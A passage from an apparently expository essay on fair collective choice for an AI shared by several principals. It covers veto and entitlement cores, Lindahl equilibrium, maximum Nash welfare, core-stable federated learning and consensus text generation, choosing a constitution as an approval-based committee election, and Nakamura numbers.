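Chooi and colleagues suggest bringing intensity back in a different way, by giving more weight to options with higher utility. If we scale each party's payoffs to add up to 1 and average them, Z has a weight of 0.66 and X and Y have 0.17 each. The hospital can no longer block Z, and the charity can block both X and Y, so only Z survives. But the result again depends on the numbers used to represent each party's preferences. Adding 100 to each of the charity's payoffs changes none of its preferences, even over lotteries, yet Z's weight falls to 0.41 and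 Y is again the only option that survives.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, also ask people whether they find each option acceptable. Nobody may help to block an option that they accept. If the hospital accepts all three policies, it cannot block Z, but the charity can still block X, so Y and Z remain and the parties can choose between them later. This rule also avoids a flaw in the original veto core, which can select an option that nobody accepts even when nearly everyone accepts nearly all the others. The charity's protection still depends on the hospital's honesty, because the hospital could regain its veto by calling Z unacceptable.

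A core that ignores preference intensity is often too large to settle a dispute. This was true of the fallback core for the bank, the airline and the charity. The principals can use an ordinal rule to choose among the stable arrangements. With the original fallbacks, max-quantile would give an equal split. If the bank could get 60 alone and no pair could do better by leaving together, max-quantile would give (60, 20, 20). The veto core is usually smaller but, like an entitlement, it does not bind a principal who can leave.

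## AI behaviour as a public good: Lindahl equilibrium

Each coalition can have a proportional share of the AI's time instead of a proportional share of the vetoes. If no principal dislikes any of the policies, Scarf's theorem then guarantees that some division of the time is stable, but it does not identify which one. The economist Duncan Foley gave a more direct answer in 1970, using an idea that Erik Lindahl put forward in 1919. People who share a public service all get the same service but value it differently, so Lindahl proposed charging them different prices.

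### Shares of the AI's time

Suppose n principals have equal claims on an AI. Let xⱼ be the share of its time that goes to project j, and let vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 be principal i's payoff if the AI spent all its time on that project. Principal i's payoff from a division x is then uᵢ(x) = Σⱼ vᵢⱼxⱼ.

Coalition S may direct a fraction |S|/n of the AI's time. It blocks x if it can use that fraction on a plan z that gives every member more than x does, counting the rest of the time as giving them nothing. The *entitlement core* contains every division that no coalition blocks. The same arithmetic applies if the principals divide the probability in a lottery over policies instead of the AI's time.

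A single principal can direct 1/n of the time to its favourite project, so every division in this core gives each principal at least 1/n of its best possible payoff. If half the principals have identical preferences, each of them gets at least half of its best possible payoff.

Letting each principal direct its own 1/n share respects these claims, but it can leave everyone worse off than a joint choice would. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) show this in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, which studies the same core for residents who decide how a city spends part of its budget. Suppose that, with the whole budget, one project would give 3/5 to each person in half the population, a second would give 3/5 to each person in the other half, and a third would give everyone 2/5. If each resident funds a favourite, everyone gets 3/10, which is less than the 2/5 they would get from putting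 the whole budget into the third project.

### Personal prices

A *Lindahl equilibrium* avoids this waste by giving each principal an imaginary budget of 1/n and its own price pᵢⱼ for each project. No money changes hands. A division x is an equilibrium if some set of prices, none of them negative, meets three conditions:

- Everyone can afford x, so principal i's prices for it add up to at most 1/n.
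- Nobody can afford anything better. Any plan that principal i prefers to x would cost i more than 1/n.
- The prices cover the costs. If all of the AI's time costs 1, the principals' prices for a project add up to exactly 1 if the AI works on it, and to no more than 1 if it does not.

In a Lindahl equilibrium, each person faces their own prices and everyone chooses the same x, whereas in an ordinary market people face the same prices and buy different things.

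Foley proved that such an equilibrium lies in the core, and the argument is short. Suppose coalition S could use its |S|/n of the time on a plan z that every member prefers to x. No member can afford z, so each would have to pay more than 1/n for it, and together they would have to pay more than |S|/n. But all the principals' prices for a project add up to at most 1, so the members' prices for z cannot exceed the time it uses, which is at most |S|/n. In symbols,

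|S|/n < Σᵢ∈S Σⱼ pᵢⱼzⱼ ≤ Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ |S|/n,

which is impossible. No coalition can therefore block x.

Foley's proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that everyone values every good at least a little. That may not hold for a shared AI, since a drug company may put no value on diagnosis. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2026) proves existence without that assumption when payoffs are linear.

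### The highest product of payoffs

With linear payoffs, principals can find an equilibrium without setting prices if they choose the division that maximizes the product of their payoffs. Economists call this rule maximum Nash welfare, after the Nash bargaining solution.

To see why this works, let x be the division with the highest product and move a small fraction ε of the AI's time from x to project j. Principal i's payoff changes by ε(vᵢⱼ − uᵢ(x)), which is a proportional change of ε(vᵢⱼ/uᵢ(x) − 1). If these proportional changes added up to more than 0, the product would rise. They cannot, so

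Σᵢ vᵢⱼ/uᵢ(x) ≤ n for every project j.

Let the prices be pᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼ/(n·uᵢ(x)). The inequality implies that the prices for each project add up to at most 1. A plan's cost to principal i is proportional to i's payoff from it, and x costs i its whole budget of 1/n, so i cannot afford any plan it prefers to x. Together the principals pay 1 for x, which is possible only if the prices for every project the AI works on add up to exactly 1. All three conditions therefore hold.

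Conversely, every equilibrium has the highest product if the AI can usefully spend any amount of time on any project. Kroer and Peters credit Fain, Goel and Munagala with the proof.

If the principals have unequal claims, each payoff in the product is raised to the power of that principal's share. With the bank, the airline and the charity holding 50%, 30% and 20% of the resources, the AI would spend all its time on the security research worth 60 to each of them. The bank's price covers 50% of the cost of that research, the airline's 30% and the charity's 20%.

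The definition so far lets a principal consider buying more time than the AI has. If we rule this out, as Gul and Pesendorfer (2020) do in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, the equilibrium need not be unique. In their example, Ann and Bob divide a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. Maximising the product of their utilities gives Ann the peanut butter cake and Bob the chocolate cake. Ann could argue that they should split the chocolate cake, since the peanut butter cake is no use to Bob anyway.

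Under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, both outcomes and everything between them are equilibria. Ann's preferred outcome is an equilibrium only at prices that charge her nothing for the plan in which Bob gets the chocolate cake, even though she values that plan too. If she could demand unlimited amounts, she would demand an infinite amount of it, so those prices could not support an equilibrium. Foley's argument holds under either definition, because a coalition's plan never uses more time than the AI has.

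### A majority, a minority and a compromise

Suppose 100 people share an AI. Of projects A and B, 60 people value only A and 40 value only B, and each gets a payoff of 1 if the AI spends all its time on the one they value. A compromise project, C, is worth 0.7 to everyone. A majority vote would choose A.

Spending all the AI's time on C is stable. The 60 A-supporters could direct 60% of the time to A, but that would give them only 0.6 each, less than the 0.7 they get from C. The 40 B-supporters could get only 0.4 each from B. Lindahl prices support the same outcome. Everyone pays 1/100 for C, which covers its cost of 1. An A-supporter would have to pay 1/70 for all the AI's time on A, so a budget of 1/100 buys 70% of it, which is also worth 0.7. The A-supporters' prices for A add up to 60/70, or about 0.86, which is less than the cost, so the AI does no work on A. It does no work on B either,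 because the total there is only about 0.57.

The core also contains divisions in which the AI spends up to 3/7 of its time on A, or up to 1/7 on B, and the rest on C. At the Lindahl prices, the AI spends all its time on C.

If C is worth only 0.55, the 60 block it, since they can get 0.6 from A by themselves. Let a be the share of time on A, with the rest on C. The A-supporters get 0.55 + 0.45a and the B-supporters get 0.55(1 − a), so the product is

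(0.55 + 0.45a)⁶⁰ × (0.55(1 − a))⁴⁰,

which is largest at a = 1/9. The AI spends 1/9 of its time on A and 8/9 on C, and the payoffs are 0.6 and about 0.49. Other common rules fail in this case:

| Rule | Division of time | Each A-supporter gets | Each B-supporter gets | Who blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | All on A | 1 | 0 | The 40 |
| Best result for the worst-off | All on C | 0.55 | 0.55 | The 60 |
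| Each person directs 1% | 60% on A, 40% on B | 0.6 | 0.4 | All 100 |
| Highest product | 1/9 on A, 8/9 on C | 0.6 | 0.49 | Nobody |

The A-supporters might still object to the last row, because they get no more than they could have had without the compromise and the minority gets the whole gain. Putting 3/11 on A and 8/11 on C would reverse this, giving the A-supporters 0.67 and the minority 0.4, and this division is also in the core.

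Kroer and Peters describe a procedure that reaches the highest product. In each round, every principal splits its own share of the time among the projects in proportion to the payoff it got from each in the previous round. If the AI starts by dividing its time equally among the three projects, an A-supporter gets 0.33 from A and 0.18 from C, so it puts about 65% of its share into A. After one round, the AI spends 39% of its time on A, 26% on B and 35% on C. With further rounds, A's share approaches 1/9, B's approaches 0 and C's approaches 8/9. Each principal needs to know only its own payoffs and the current division.

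### Where zero lies

Multiplying one principal's payoffs by a positive number does not change the Lindahl equilibrium, because it scales both sides of every comparison the principal makes. But adding a constant to the payoffs from every project can change the equilibrium substantially.

Suppose C is worth 0.55, and each project turns out to be worth 1 more to the A-supporters than we thought because they benefit from anything the AI does. They still rank every division of the AI's full time as before. But 60% of the time on A is now worth 1.2 to them and C alone is worth 1.55, so they no longer block C. The division with the highest product now gives about 39% of the time to B, 61% to C and none to A. On the old scale, the A-supporters' payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

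This makes sense if 0 is the value of an idle AI. People who benefit from any work it does would lose more by taking their share of the time and giving up the rest, so they have less ground for complaint. But it is a serious problem if the numbers come from observed behaviour. Alamdari and colleagues pointed out that we cannot infer the scale of a person's rewards from behaviour, and we cannot infer the zero point from it either.

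The core also fails when all payoffs are negative, because it is then empty. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) studies choices of this kind, such as where a community should put a landfill. Any coalition smaller than the whole group can block a policy x by proposing x itself for only the coalition's share of the time, since a fraction of the harm is better than all of it.

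Cookson and colleagues propose the *completion core*, in which each member of a coalition assumes that the rest of the time goes to the policy that is worst for that member. Adding a constant to a member's utilities no longer matters, since it raises the utility of the worst policy along with the others. The completion core is the same as the entitlement core with each principal's utility for their worst policy set to 0.

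But the answer now depends on which policies are on the list. In the example, suppose someone adds a policy D that would give the A-supporters −1 and the B-supporters 0. Nobody wants D, but setting each person's worst policy to 0 adds 1 to the A-supporters' utility from every other policy, and they lose the time on A exactly as before. Whoever writes the list could use this to weaken a group.

Prices do not solve the problem for harmful options either. In another example from Cookson and colleagues, one option costs principal 1 one unit and principal 2 nothing, and the other costs principal 1 half a unit and principal 2 one unit. Always choosing the second option is a Lindahl equilibrium for costs, although choosing between the two by coin toss would halve principal 2's expected cost.

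*Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026) adapts personal prices to rankings, so it doesn't need payoff numbers. Some of the properties that usually put an equilibrium in the core generally fail when people rank a fixed list of outcomes, so the paper uses the adapted prices to construct randomised and approximate core solutions.

### Training one model for several owners

The choice of zero already mattered in 2022, when *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* applied this kind of core to models that several organisations train together. The paper defines an organisation's payoff as M minus its loss, where loss measures the model's errors on that organisation's data and M is slightly more than the loss from the worst possible model. It proves that a stable model exists under fairly general conditions. Its training method, CoreFed, maximises the product of the payoffs. In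 experiments, CoreFed came closer to a stable model than FedAvg, the standard method, which averages the organisations' updates. The two methods had similar accuracy.

The paper argues that averaging gives too much weight to organisations with bad data. In a version of its example with simple numbers, three hospitals share a model, and no model works well on hospital 3's data. Model X gives them losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and model Y gives 10, 10 and 900. Y has the lower average loss, although its loss is ten times higher for hospitals 1 and 2 and only 10% lower for hospital 3.

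If X and Y are the only possible models, M is about 10 for hospitals 1 and 2, and their payoffs are about 0 from Y and 9 from X. Because they are two thirds of the group, their payoff from X is multiplied by two thirds when they try to block Y. That gives 6, which is more than 0, so they block Y. Now add a third model that would give them a loss of 100. M rises to about 100, and their payoffs become about 90 from Y and 99 from X. Two thirds of 99 is 66, which is less than 90, so they can no longer block Y, even though nobody would use the third model.

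This core is also weaker than one based on shares of time, because it scales down a coalition's payoff instead of its resources. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) distinguishes the two versions. They coincide when payoffs are linear. But if the first hours of work are the most useful, half the time yields more than half the payoff, so a coalition that can count only half the payoff has fewer objections than it should.

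### Generating text that no group would block

To maximise a product of payoffs, developers of a language model need to estimate each principal's payoff from a piece of text, which they cannot do if they pool everyone's feedback first. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equal groups. One values three answers at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled comparisons, each answer beats each other answer half the time, so a model trained on them may well end up with an answer that one group values at 0. If the developers record which group made each comparison, they can estimate each group's payoffs and choose the answer with the highest product, which is the middle one.

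*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the core to the way a language model writes. The model builds a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the possible statements form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token and a complete statement at the end of each path.

In their method, a separate language model represents each person, typically given that person's opinion as input. The person's payoff from a statement is the probability that this model would generate it. The method lists the endings of the tree and finds the lottery over them with the highest product of expected payoffs. It then converts the lottery into probabilities for the next token at each step. If the endings that pass through a given point have a total probability of 0.2, and the ones that continue with a particular token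 have a total of 0.05, the writer chooses that token a quarter of the time. Following these probabilities from the start reproduces the lottery, so the writing procedure is in the core.

Blair and Larson tested this on a toy tree with three branches at each of four steps, which gives 81 endings. They used artificial preferences instead of real people's. They gave each coalition its share of the probability and calculated the largest factor by which it could multiply every member's payoff. A coalition can block if its factor is above 1.

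They compared three ways of writing while making the preferences more polarised. When the writer always chose the ending with the highest total payoff, some coalition could gain a great deal by objecting. When it chose each of the 81 endings with equal probability, blocking became steadily easier as polarisation grew. The writer that followed the highest product stayed at a factor of 1. Their theorem already implies this, so the test mainly shows how badly the other two can do.

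Real statements are harder to handle because the number of possible endings grows exponentially with length. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at once, but the result is in the core only relative to the statements those blocks can form. They prove that if the blocks leave out the statements everyone likes, the product can fall short of the true maximum by any factor.

The payoffs are also doubtful. Blair and Larson compared a language model's probabilities with the ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion, and found a positive but fairly weak correlation. Longer texts generally have lower probabilities, so this measure also seems likely to favour short statements for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion.

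The guarantee holds only before the draw. The statement drawn may please only one group, which is tolerable for a model that answers thousands of questions but less so for a single joint declaration. When only one statement is needed, Blair and Larson aim instead for the best result for the least satisfied person, with no guarantee about the core.

### Projects that can use only so much time

We have assumed so far that any project could absorb all the AI's time. Real projects run out of useful work, and Kroer and Peters show that the allocation with the highest product of utilities can then fall outside the core.

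Suppose an AI works six hours a day for three principals, each entitled to two hours. Principals 1 and 2 benefit from a joint project that can use at most three hours. Each principal also has a private project, and every hour on a project is worth 1 to each principal who values it. The product of the three payoffs is highest when the AI spends three hours on the joint project and three on principal 3's private project, which gives each principal a payoff of 3.

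Principals 1 and 2 block this. Their four hours cover the joint project and leave half an hour for each of their private projects, which gives them 3.5 each. The product rule treats them as already well off because they agree on the joint project, so it gives all the remaining time to principal 3, who is entitled to only two hours.

A Lindahl equilibrium still exists. Principals 1 and 2 each cover half of the joint project and half an hour of their own, and principal 3 covers two hours. The payoffs are 3.5, 3.5 and 2. Kroer and Peters prove that an equilibrium always exists with limits of this kind and give a method for finding one. The method's variables are the amounts of each principal's share that go to each project, not just the project totals.

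An equilibrium can also leave time unused. If principal 1 is entitled to half the AI's time but values only one project, which can use only a quarter, the remaining quarter may go unused even though principal 2 has work for it. Other prices use all the time, but they make principal 1 pay toward a project it does not value.

### Misreported payoffs

All these methods depend on what the principals say they want. Fain, Goel and Munagala describe the free-rider problem, in which a person who benefits from a popular project claims not to, and so shifts some of the budget toward a private favourite.

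In the example where C is worth 0.7 to everyone, suppose one A-supporter claims that C is worthless. The product would then be 0 if the AI did no work on A, so the rule puts about 6% of the time into A and the rest into C. The liar's true payoff rises from 0.7 to about 0.717. If all 60 A-supporters make the same claim, the AI drops C and divides its time 60–40 between A and B, and they get only 0.6. They do better if they all claim that C is worth 0.4. The AI then spends a third of its time on A and the rest on C, which gives the A-supporters 0.8 and the B-supporters 0.47 instead of 0.7.

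A single lie usually makes little difference in a large group, but not always. In another example from Fain, Goel and Munagala, one person gets 1/3 from project 1 and 2/3 from project 2, a second person has the opposite preferences, and everyone else is indifferent. Honest reports split the budget equally. If the first person claims to value only project 2, the whole budget goes there, and their payoff rises from 1/2 to 2/3 however many people take part.

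A successful lie of this kind requires precise knowledge of what the others want. Fain and colleagues note that the incentive to lie vanishes in large groups if people know only the general distribution of preferences. They also design a randomised method for large groups under which nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying. This would probably protect a city's residents well, but it would not protect three companies sharing an AI, since they are few and may know each other's business well.

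The same problem arises in training on human feedback. Zhong and colleagues assume the people giving feedback do not behave strategically, and they report that Kleine Buening and colleagues found in 2025 that methods of this kind, including their own, can reward misreporting.

### When a share is worth little alone

The entitlement core protects a small group only if a small share of the AI is useful to that group. Suppose two principals each have a project that is worth 1 if it gets at least 60% of the AI's time and nothing otherwise. Each can direct only half the time, which is too little for either project. Giving all the time to principal 1 is therefore stable, even though principal 2 gets nothing. Training a large model or running a long experiment could easily have this kind of threshold.

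Dividing probability instead of time solves the problem in theory. Each principal then has a 50% chance of directing the whole AI, which is worth 1/2, so an outcome that gives principal 2 nothing is no longer stable. Companies might accept such a gamble for a month of computing time, but states would probably refuse to decide a powerful AI's aims by lottery.

A share can also lose its value because of what the AI does with the rest of its time. If a charity directs 1% of the AI's time and other principals use the remaining 99% to undo its work, valuing that 99% at zero is far too optimistic. The completion core goes to the opposite extreme by assuming that everyone else does the worst thing possible, so a lone principal has few credible objections.

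Some decisions cannot be divided. A company that writes a fixed list of principles for its model has to include each principle or leave it out. Without lotteries or time-sharing, a stable choice may not exist.

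## Choosing a fixed list of principles

Some developers train a language model on a written list of principles, often called a constitution. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drafted one from the views of about 1,000 Americans. Participants voted for or against each proposed principle, or abstained.

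The closest theory for choosing a fixed list of principles is that of committee elections, in which voters pick a fixed number of winners from a longer list of candidates. Its theorems concern elections in general, and treating principles as candidates is a modelling choice. The theorems also count all principles equally, although training may give some much more influence than others.

### How many principles a group can claim

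Suppose n people choose k principles. Each person approves some of the candidates, and a person's payoff from a list is the number of principles on it that they approve. A coalition can propose a list if it has at least n/k members for each principle on that list. It blocks the current list if every member approves more principles on the proposed list than on the current one. Chen and Hatschka (2026), in *Multi-Winner Voting Games in TU and NTU*, point out that the lists no coalition blocks form a core with non-transferable utility.

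Suppose 1,000 people are filling 10 slots, so any group of 100 can claim one slot. Of the 1,000, 800 approve only the same ten principles about helpfulness, and 200 approve only the same five about privacy. Choosing the principles with the most approvals fills all ten slots with helpfulness principles and gives the 200 nothing. The 200 can claim two slots and fill them with privacy principles, which would give each of them two principles they approve instead of none, so they block the list.

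Only lists with eight helpfulness principles and two privacy principles are stable. The 200 still block a list with nine helpfulness principles and one privacy principle, and the 800 block a list with seven and three because they can claim eight slots.

If people could trade approvals like money, the majority could keep all ten slots. Each of the 800 would give up 0.5 of their payoff of 10, enough to give each of the 200 a payoff of 2. Chen and Hatschka prove that a stable division always exists in this transferable version.

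### Why rounding is not enough

In September 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that a stable list always exists when transfers are not allowed. This had been an open problem since 2017.

A Lindahl equilibrium gives a stable outcome if the list can include fractions of principles, so an obvious approach is to round the fractions. The resulting whole list is stable if it gives everyone at least their payoff from the fractional list, rounded down. Payoffs from whole lists are whole numbers, so anyone who gained from a rival list would also get more from it than from the fractional list, which is already stable. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) shows that such a whole list always exists with at most five types of people, meaning five different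 sets of approvals.

With six types, there may be no list of whole principles that gives everyone at least as much as a fractional list does. Suppose six people fill three slots. Each pair among persons 1, 2 and 3 has one principle that only those two approve, and so does each pair among persons 4, 5 and 6. Including half of each of the six principles gives everyone a payoff of 1. But any three whole principles include two from the same trio, and one person approves both and gets 2. The six payoffs add up to 6, so someone else must get 0. A stable list still exists in this example. A computer search helped extend the existence proof to seven types, but the method became impractical beyond that.

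### A certificate of stability

The September proof uses imaginary payments. Each person has a budget of 1, which they divide between the principles they approve on the list and a reserve. A list is stable if some set of payments meets four conditions:

- Each person's payments and reserve add up to 1.
- Nobody pays more for any one principle than they keep in reserve.
- The supporters of each omitted principle hold less than n/k in reserve between them.
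- Each principle on the list receives at most n/k.

In the example with 1,000 people, if the list has eight helpfulness principles and two privacy principles, each of the 800 can put 1/9 toward each of their eight principles and keep 1/9. Each of the 200 can put 1/3 toward each of their two and keep 1/3. Each helpfulness principle then receives about 89 and each privacy principle about 67, and the supporters of any omitted principle of either kind hold the same amount in reserve. All these amounts are below 100. If the list has only helpfulness principles, the 200 support nothing on it and keep their full 200 in reserve, which breaks the third condition.

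To see why the conditions rule out blocking, suppose a coalition S could afford a list T that every member prefers. For each principle in T that they approve, members pay their existing payment if it is already on the current list and their whole reserve if it is not. Each member gains more approved principles than they lose, and each new one costs them at least as much as any they lost. The new payments therefore cover the lost ones, with at least one left over to use up the reserve. Each member pays at least 1, so the coalition pays at least |S|.

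But each principle in T on the current list receives at most n/k, and each new one receives less than n/k. Since T has at least one new principle, the coalition pays less than |T| · n/k, which is at most |S| because the coalition can afford T. This is a contradiction.

The four conditions are equivalent to a slightly stronger property that Becker and colleagues call *core+*, which also rules out objections in which people partially join a coalition or propose fractions of principles. A linear program can quickly check whether suitable payments exist, whereas checking the ordinary core directly is much harder.

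### Where proportional approval voting fails

The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed proportional approval voting (PAV) in 1895. Each person's first approved principle on a list adds 1 to the list's score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the list with the highest score wins. In the example, PAV picks the stable split of eight and two.

PAV amounts to having each person who approves u principles on the list pay 1/(u + 1) for each and keep 1/(u + 1). These payments always meet the first three conditions, but they can break the fourth if people pay too much for a popular principle.

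An example from the paper on seven voter types, scaled up here to 900 people, shows this. Three groups of 300 people fill 18 slots, so there are 50 people per slot. Groups 1 and 2 approve the same ten principles, and each also approves one of its own. Group 3 approves eight others. PAV picks the ten shared principles and group 3's eight, so members of groups 1, 2 and 3 get 10, 10 and 8 principles they approve. Replacing one of group 3's principles with group 1's own would lower the PAV score, because it would add 300/11 ≈ 27 and remove 300/8 = 37.5.

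Groups 1 and 2 block this list. Together they can claim 12 slots, enough for all 12 principles they like, which would give each person 11 principles they approve. No payments could certify the PAV list either. The ten shared principles can receive at most 500 in total, so the 600 people who approve them must have at least 100 left. One of the two groups therefore has at least 50 left, which is enough to pay for its own principle.

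Replacing one of group 3's principles with one for group 1 alone makes the list stable. Group 1 can contribute 0.07 to each shared principle and 0.15 to its own, and keep 0.15. Group 2 can contribute 0.09 to each shared principle and keep 0.1. Group 3 can contribute 1/8 to each of its seven principles and keep 1/8. These contributions satisfy all four conditions, but only because groups 1 and 2 contribute unequally to the shared principles.

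PAV does better on short lists. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) proves that for up to eight slots, at least one of PAV's winning lists is stable, although an unstable list may tie with it.

### The harmonic entropy rule

To allow unequal payments, Becker and colleagues replace the PAV score with *harmonic entropy*, which measures how evenly a person divides their budget. A budget split into d equal parts scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), as under PAV, and an unequal split scores less.

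To score an unequal budget, we repeatedly add a new part by trimming the largest parts to a common level and giving the new part that same amount. By definition, each step raises the score by the size of the largest part before the step. For example, (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) becomes (5/18, 5/18, 1/6, 5/18), and two more steps give six equal parts of 1/6. Six equal parts score about 2.28. Subtracting the 1/2, 5/18 and 5/24 added by the three steps gives the original budget a score of about 1.30, compared with 1.5 for three equal parts.

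For each list, the rule considers all payments that meet every condition except the one on omitted principles, and finds those with the highest total harmonic entropy. It then picks the list with the highest total.

The missing condition also holds, by a swap argument. Suppose 1,000 people fill 10 slots, and the supporters of some omitted principle hold at least 100 in reserve. Suppose this principle joins the list as an eleventh, and each supporter pays for it by adding a new part to their budget. Each supporter's score then rises by their reserve, which is the largest part, so the total rises by at least 100. If the new principle would receive more than 100, a mixture of the old and new payments brings it down to 100, and the total still rises by at least 100.

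One of the eleven principles must now be deleted. People spend their reserves on approved principles that have not yet received 100. They have only 1,000 between them, so some principle receives at most 1,000/11 ≈ 91. We delete that principle, and its supporters keep their payments for it as their new reserves. Becker and colleagues prove that, with suitably chosen payments, the deletion lowers the total by no more than the principle received. The swap therefore raises the total by at least 9, which is impossible if the original list had the highest total.

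The argument works for any list that no single swap improves by 9 or more, so a computer can start from any list and keep making swaps that raise the total by at least half that much. The total can't exceed 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 2,929, so the computer reaches a stable list of ten principles after at most 644 swaps, however many people vote. With 100 candidate principles, it checks at most 900 swaps in each round, solving a linear program for each.

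The Lean proof checker has verified a proof of the existence theorem. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found both the rule and the proof in a long session with the three researchers, who had at first asked only for an approximate result.

They also show that a stable list exists even if a group needs just over n/(k + 1) people for each slot it claims, so 182 people out of 1,000 could claim two of ten slots. The theorem does not extend to weak blocking, in which only one member has to gain and none may lose. If four people fill two slots and each approves a different principle, two of them always get nothing. Those two can claim a slot for one of them, which leaves the other no worse off.

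### When people rank lists

Approval ballots allow only two attitudes to a principle. If people can rank lists more finely, the core can be empty, as Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Group Fairness in Committee Selection*, show with six people who pick three principles from A to F. Each person judges a list by their favourite principle on it. Persons 1 to 3 prefer A, B and C to the rest, in these orders:

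| Person | Favourite | Next | Last of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 4 to 6 have the same kind of cycle over D, E and F. Any list of three principles includes at most one from A, B and C or at most one from D, E and F. If A is the only one from the first set, persons 2 and 3 block, because they both prefer C and two people out of six can claim one slot. If B is the only one, persons 1 and 3 block with A, and if C is the only one, persons 1 and 2 block with B.

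The same cycle makes the core empty if people give each principle a value and add up the values, but it cannot arise if they approve principles instead. For example, if each person approves their top two, person 3 already has an approved principle when A is on the list and gains nothing from switching to C.

Weaker guarantees still hold when values differ. *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) adapts harmonic entropy to principles with unequal values and costs, where cost could represent a principle's length. A coalition may still have a better option than the resulting list, but at least one member would gain less than 1 from it, on a scale where no single principle is worth more than 1 to anyone.

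Another approach is to require more people for each slot. Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*, allow any ranking of whole lists in which adding a principle never makes a list worse. They proved that a stable list always exists if a coalition needs 32 times the usual number of people, and that no factor below 2 can work in general. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* lowered the factor to 6.24 in 2026.

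That is still a weak guarantee for a short list. With 1,000 people and ten slots, a coalition would need 624 people for each principle it proposes. No coalition could be large enough to propose two, so the guarantee rules out only lists that at least 624 people like less than some single principle by itself, and it does not protect any minority.

The bound is better if people judge a list by their favourite principle on it. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) explains a proof by Song, Nguyen and Lin that it is always possible to choose five options so that no majority prefers the same omitted option to all five. For ten slots, the same formula gives a list such that at most about 30% of people prefer any given omitted principle to everything on it. Exact stability would require less than 10%.

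Lotteries can do better on average. In the cyclic example, suppose we randomly draw two principles from one set and one from the other. For any given principle, the average number of people who prefer it to the whole list drawn is 2/3, which is below the two people needed to claim a slot. Cheng and colleagues prove that a lottery with this kind of stability always exists, both for approvals and for people who judge by their favourite. After the draw, though, some pair of people still has a reason to object.

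*Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* constructs lotteries that also limit objections after the draw. Each possible list has a set of represented people, and no coalition of them can block the list once it is drawn if blocking requires a certain multiple of the usual number of people. Each person has at least a 63% chance of being represented if the multiple is 2, and about 95% if it is 4. If a company drew one constitution and used it for years, the unrepresented people would still lack this protection.

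### What approval ballots leave out

An approval ballot does not distinguish indifference from opposition. In an example from Kraiczy and colleagues, 100 people fill ten slots. A group of 60 approves 17 candidates, and the other 40 people oppose seven of these. The 40 approve ten other candidates, and the 60 are neutral about those ten. If only approvals count, all seven candidates that the 40 oppose can win. Subtracting disapprovals from approvals keeps those seven out, but the 40 still get none of the candidates they approve.

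Their share of the slots would be four, but it is debatable whether they should get all four and also keep out the seven. Kraiczy and colleagues develop an approach for each answer. One counts blocking a disliked candidate as equal to electing a favoured one, so people who use their influence to block may elect fewer of their own candidates. The other lets them keep their claim to representation, and makes a candidate with opponents harder to elect by requiring its supporters to spend more of their influence on it.

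Principles can also conflict or depend on each other. "Answer every medical question" and "never give medical advice" might each have enough support for a slot, but a model cannot follow both. A rule that the model should explain its refusals matters only if other rules make it refuse. People could express these conflicts and dependencies by ranking whole lists, but the exact theorem would no longer apply. The factor of 6.24 would not cover conflicts either, because it applies only when adding a principle never makes a list worse.

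Counting approvals also rewards repetition, since five versions of the same principle give a supporter a payoff of 5. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), which builds constitutions to match existing human judgments, found that choosing principles by their individual scores produces several very similar ones. It avoids this by picking principles that correct one another's errors. People voting on a constitution could instead merge near-duplicates before the vote, but whoever merges them would have some control over the result.

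## Voting rules, Nakamura numbers and empty cores

In the last section's examples, 200 people out of 1,000 could claim two of the ten principles. Under an ordinary voting rule they could claim none, because a coalition without the power to set the whole policy can't set any part of it.

Game theorists call a rule of this kind a *simple game*. It divides coalitions into *winning* ones, which can set the policy, and *losing* ones, which cannot. A policy is in the core if no winning coalition has an alternative that all its members prefer. A *veto player*, such as the bank with exactly half the votes, belongs to every winning coalition, so the policy cannot change without that principal's agreement.

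Scarf's condition applies to a single game in which each coalition's feasible payoffs are already known. Principals drafting a voting rule for a shared AI do not yet know what they will disagree about, so they need a rule that leaves a stable policy whatever their preferences turn out to be. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that, for a finite list of policies, whether a rule does this depends on a single number, now called its Nakamura number.

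### Coalitions with no common member

The *Nakamura number* of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. If any two of three principals can win, any two winning pairs share a member but no principal belongs to all three pairs, so the number is 3. If a principal has a veto, every winning coalition includes that principal, and the number is infinite. If the number is 2, two separate groups can each set the policy, and they could overturn each other's decisions forever, as Freixas and Kurz (2017) point out in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*.

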